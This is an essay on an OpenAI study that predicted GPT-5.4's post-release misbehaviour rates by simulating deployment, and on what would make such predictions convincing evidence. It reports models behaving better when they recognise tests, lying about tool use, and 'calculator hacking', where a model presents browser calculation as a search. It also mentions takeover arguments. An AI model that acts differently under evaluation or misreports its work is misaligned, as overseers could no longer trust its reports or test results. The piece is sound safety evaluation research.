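We would have better evidence that safety findings carry over to later systems if researchers committed in writing to predictions about a new model's behaviour before testing it, and the predictions turned out to be right. Such predictions can fail, so their success shows that the researchers understand something about what determines a model's behaviour. An explanation given after a good result is weaker evidence of this, because anyone can produce one.

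In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI predicted how often GPT-5.4 would behave badly after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each, and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. Other models then counted how often the new replies contained any of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, and the researchers based their predictions on these counts.

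One common reason why test results don't carry over to ordinary use is that models often recognise standard tests and may behave better in them. Simulated conversations avoid this problem. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were tests, it classified 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% for some traditional tests.

The predictions were quite good, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases in the GPT-5 series. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, a typical prediction might be 15. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the researchers correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84% of the time. For forbidden content such as sexual material, which is all that OpenAI's older method covers, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the older method in 7. However, only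 four of these 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, and the rest came from earlier releases that the researchers analysed in hindsight.

The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They calculate that without these differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

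They had also registered the hypothesis that their simulation would do better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but the results didn't support it. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. So a good deal of behaviour carried over from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but the rates of more than half the behaviours changed considerably.

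The study has two other weaknesses as a test of foresight. The researchers froze their predictions before looking at the real results, but they had updated their method after GPT-5.4 came out. They also made the predictions by running the finished model, so they were predicting its behaviour after release from its behaviour before release, which is easier than predicting it from the model's predecessors.

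OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a one in ten chance of including it. Companies therefore still need experts who try to make a model fail.

To justify trusting that evidence of safety carries over to a new model, researchers would have to register predictions before anyone had tested that model, and preferably before its training. The predictions would have to be more accurate than assuming that nothing changes, and include some things getting worse. If someone had used GPT-6 Astra's results and the training plans for GPT-6.1 to predict that the next model would be less honest about its work, that would have been much stronger evidence of understanding than another good score. The researchers would also have to succeed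 over several generations, including at least one with a large gain in capability or a new method of training. Twenty correct predictions about a single model are weaker evidence than they seem, because one change in training can affect many behaviours at once.

Outsiders could do some of this work and use it to check OpenAI's claims. When OpenAI repeated its simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, the results were still useful, with an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data.

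Such a record could not directly cover the case in Yudkowsky's argument about a single critical try, because no earlier model will have been able to overpower humanity. Researchers could still predict how a model will behave in new situations with lower stakes, such as when it is first given control of a company's computer systems.
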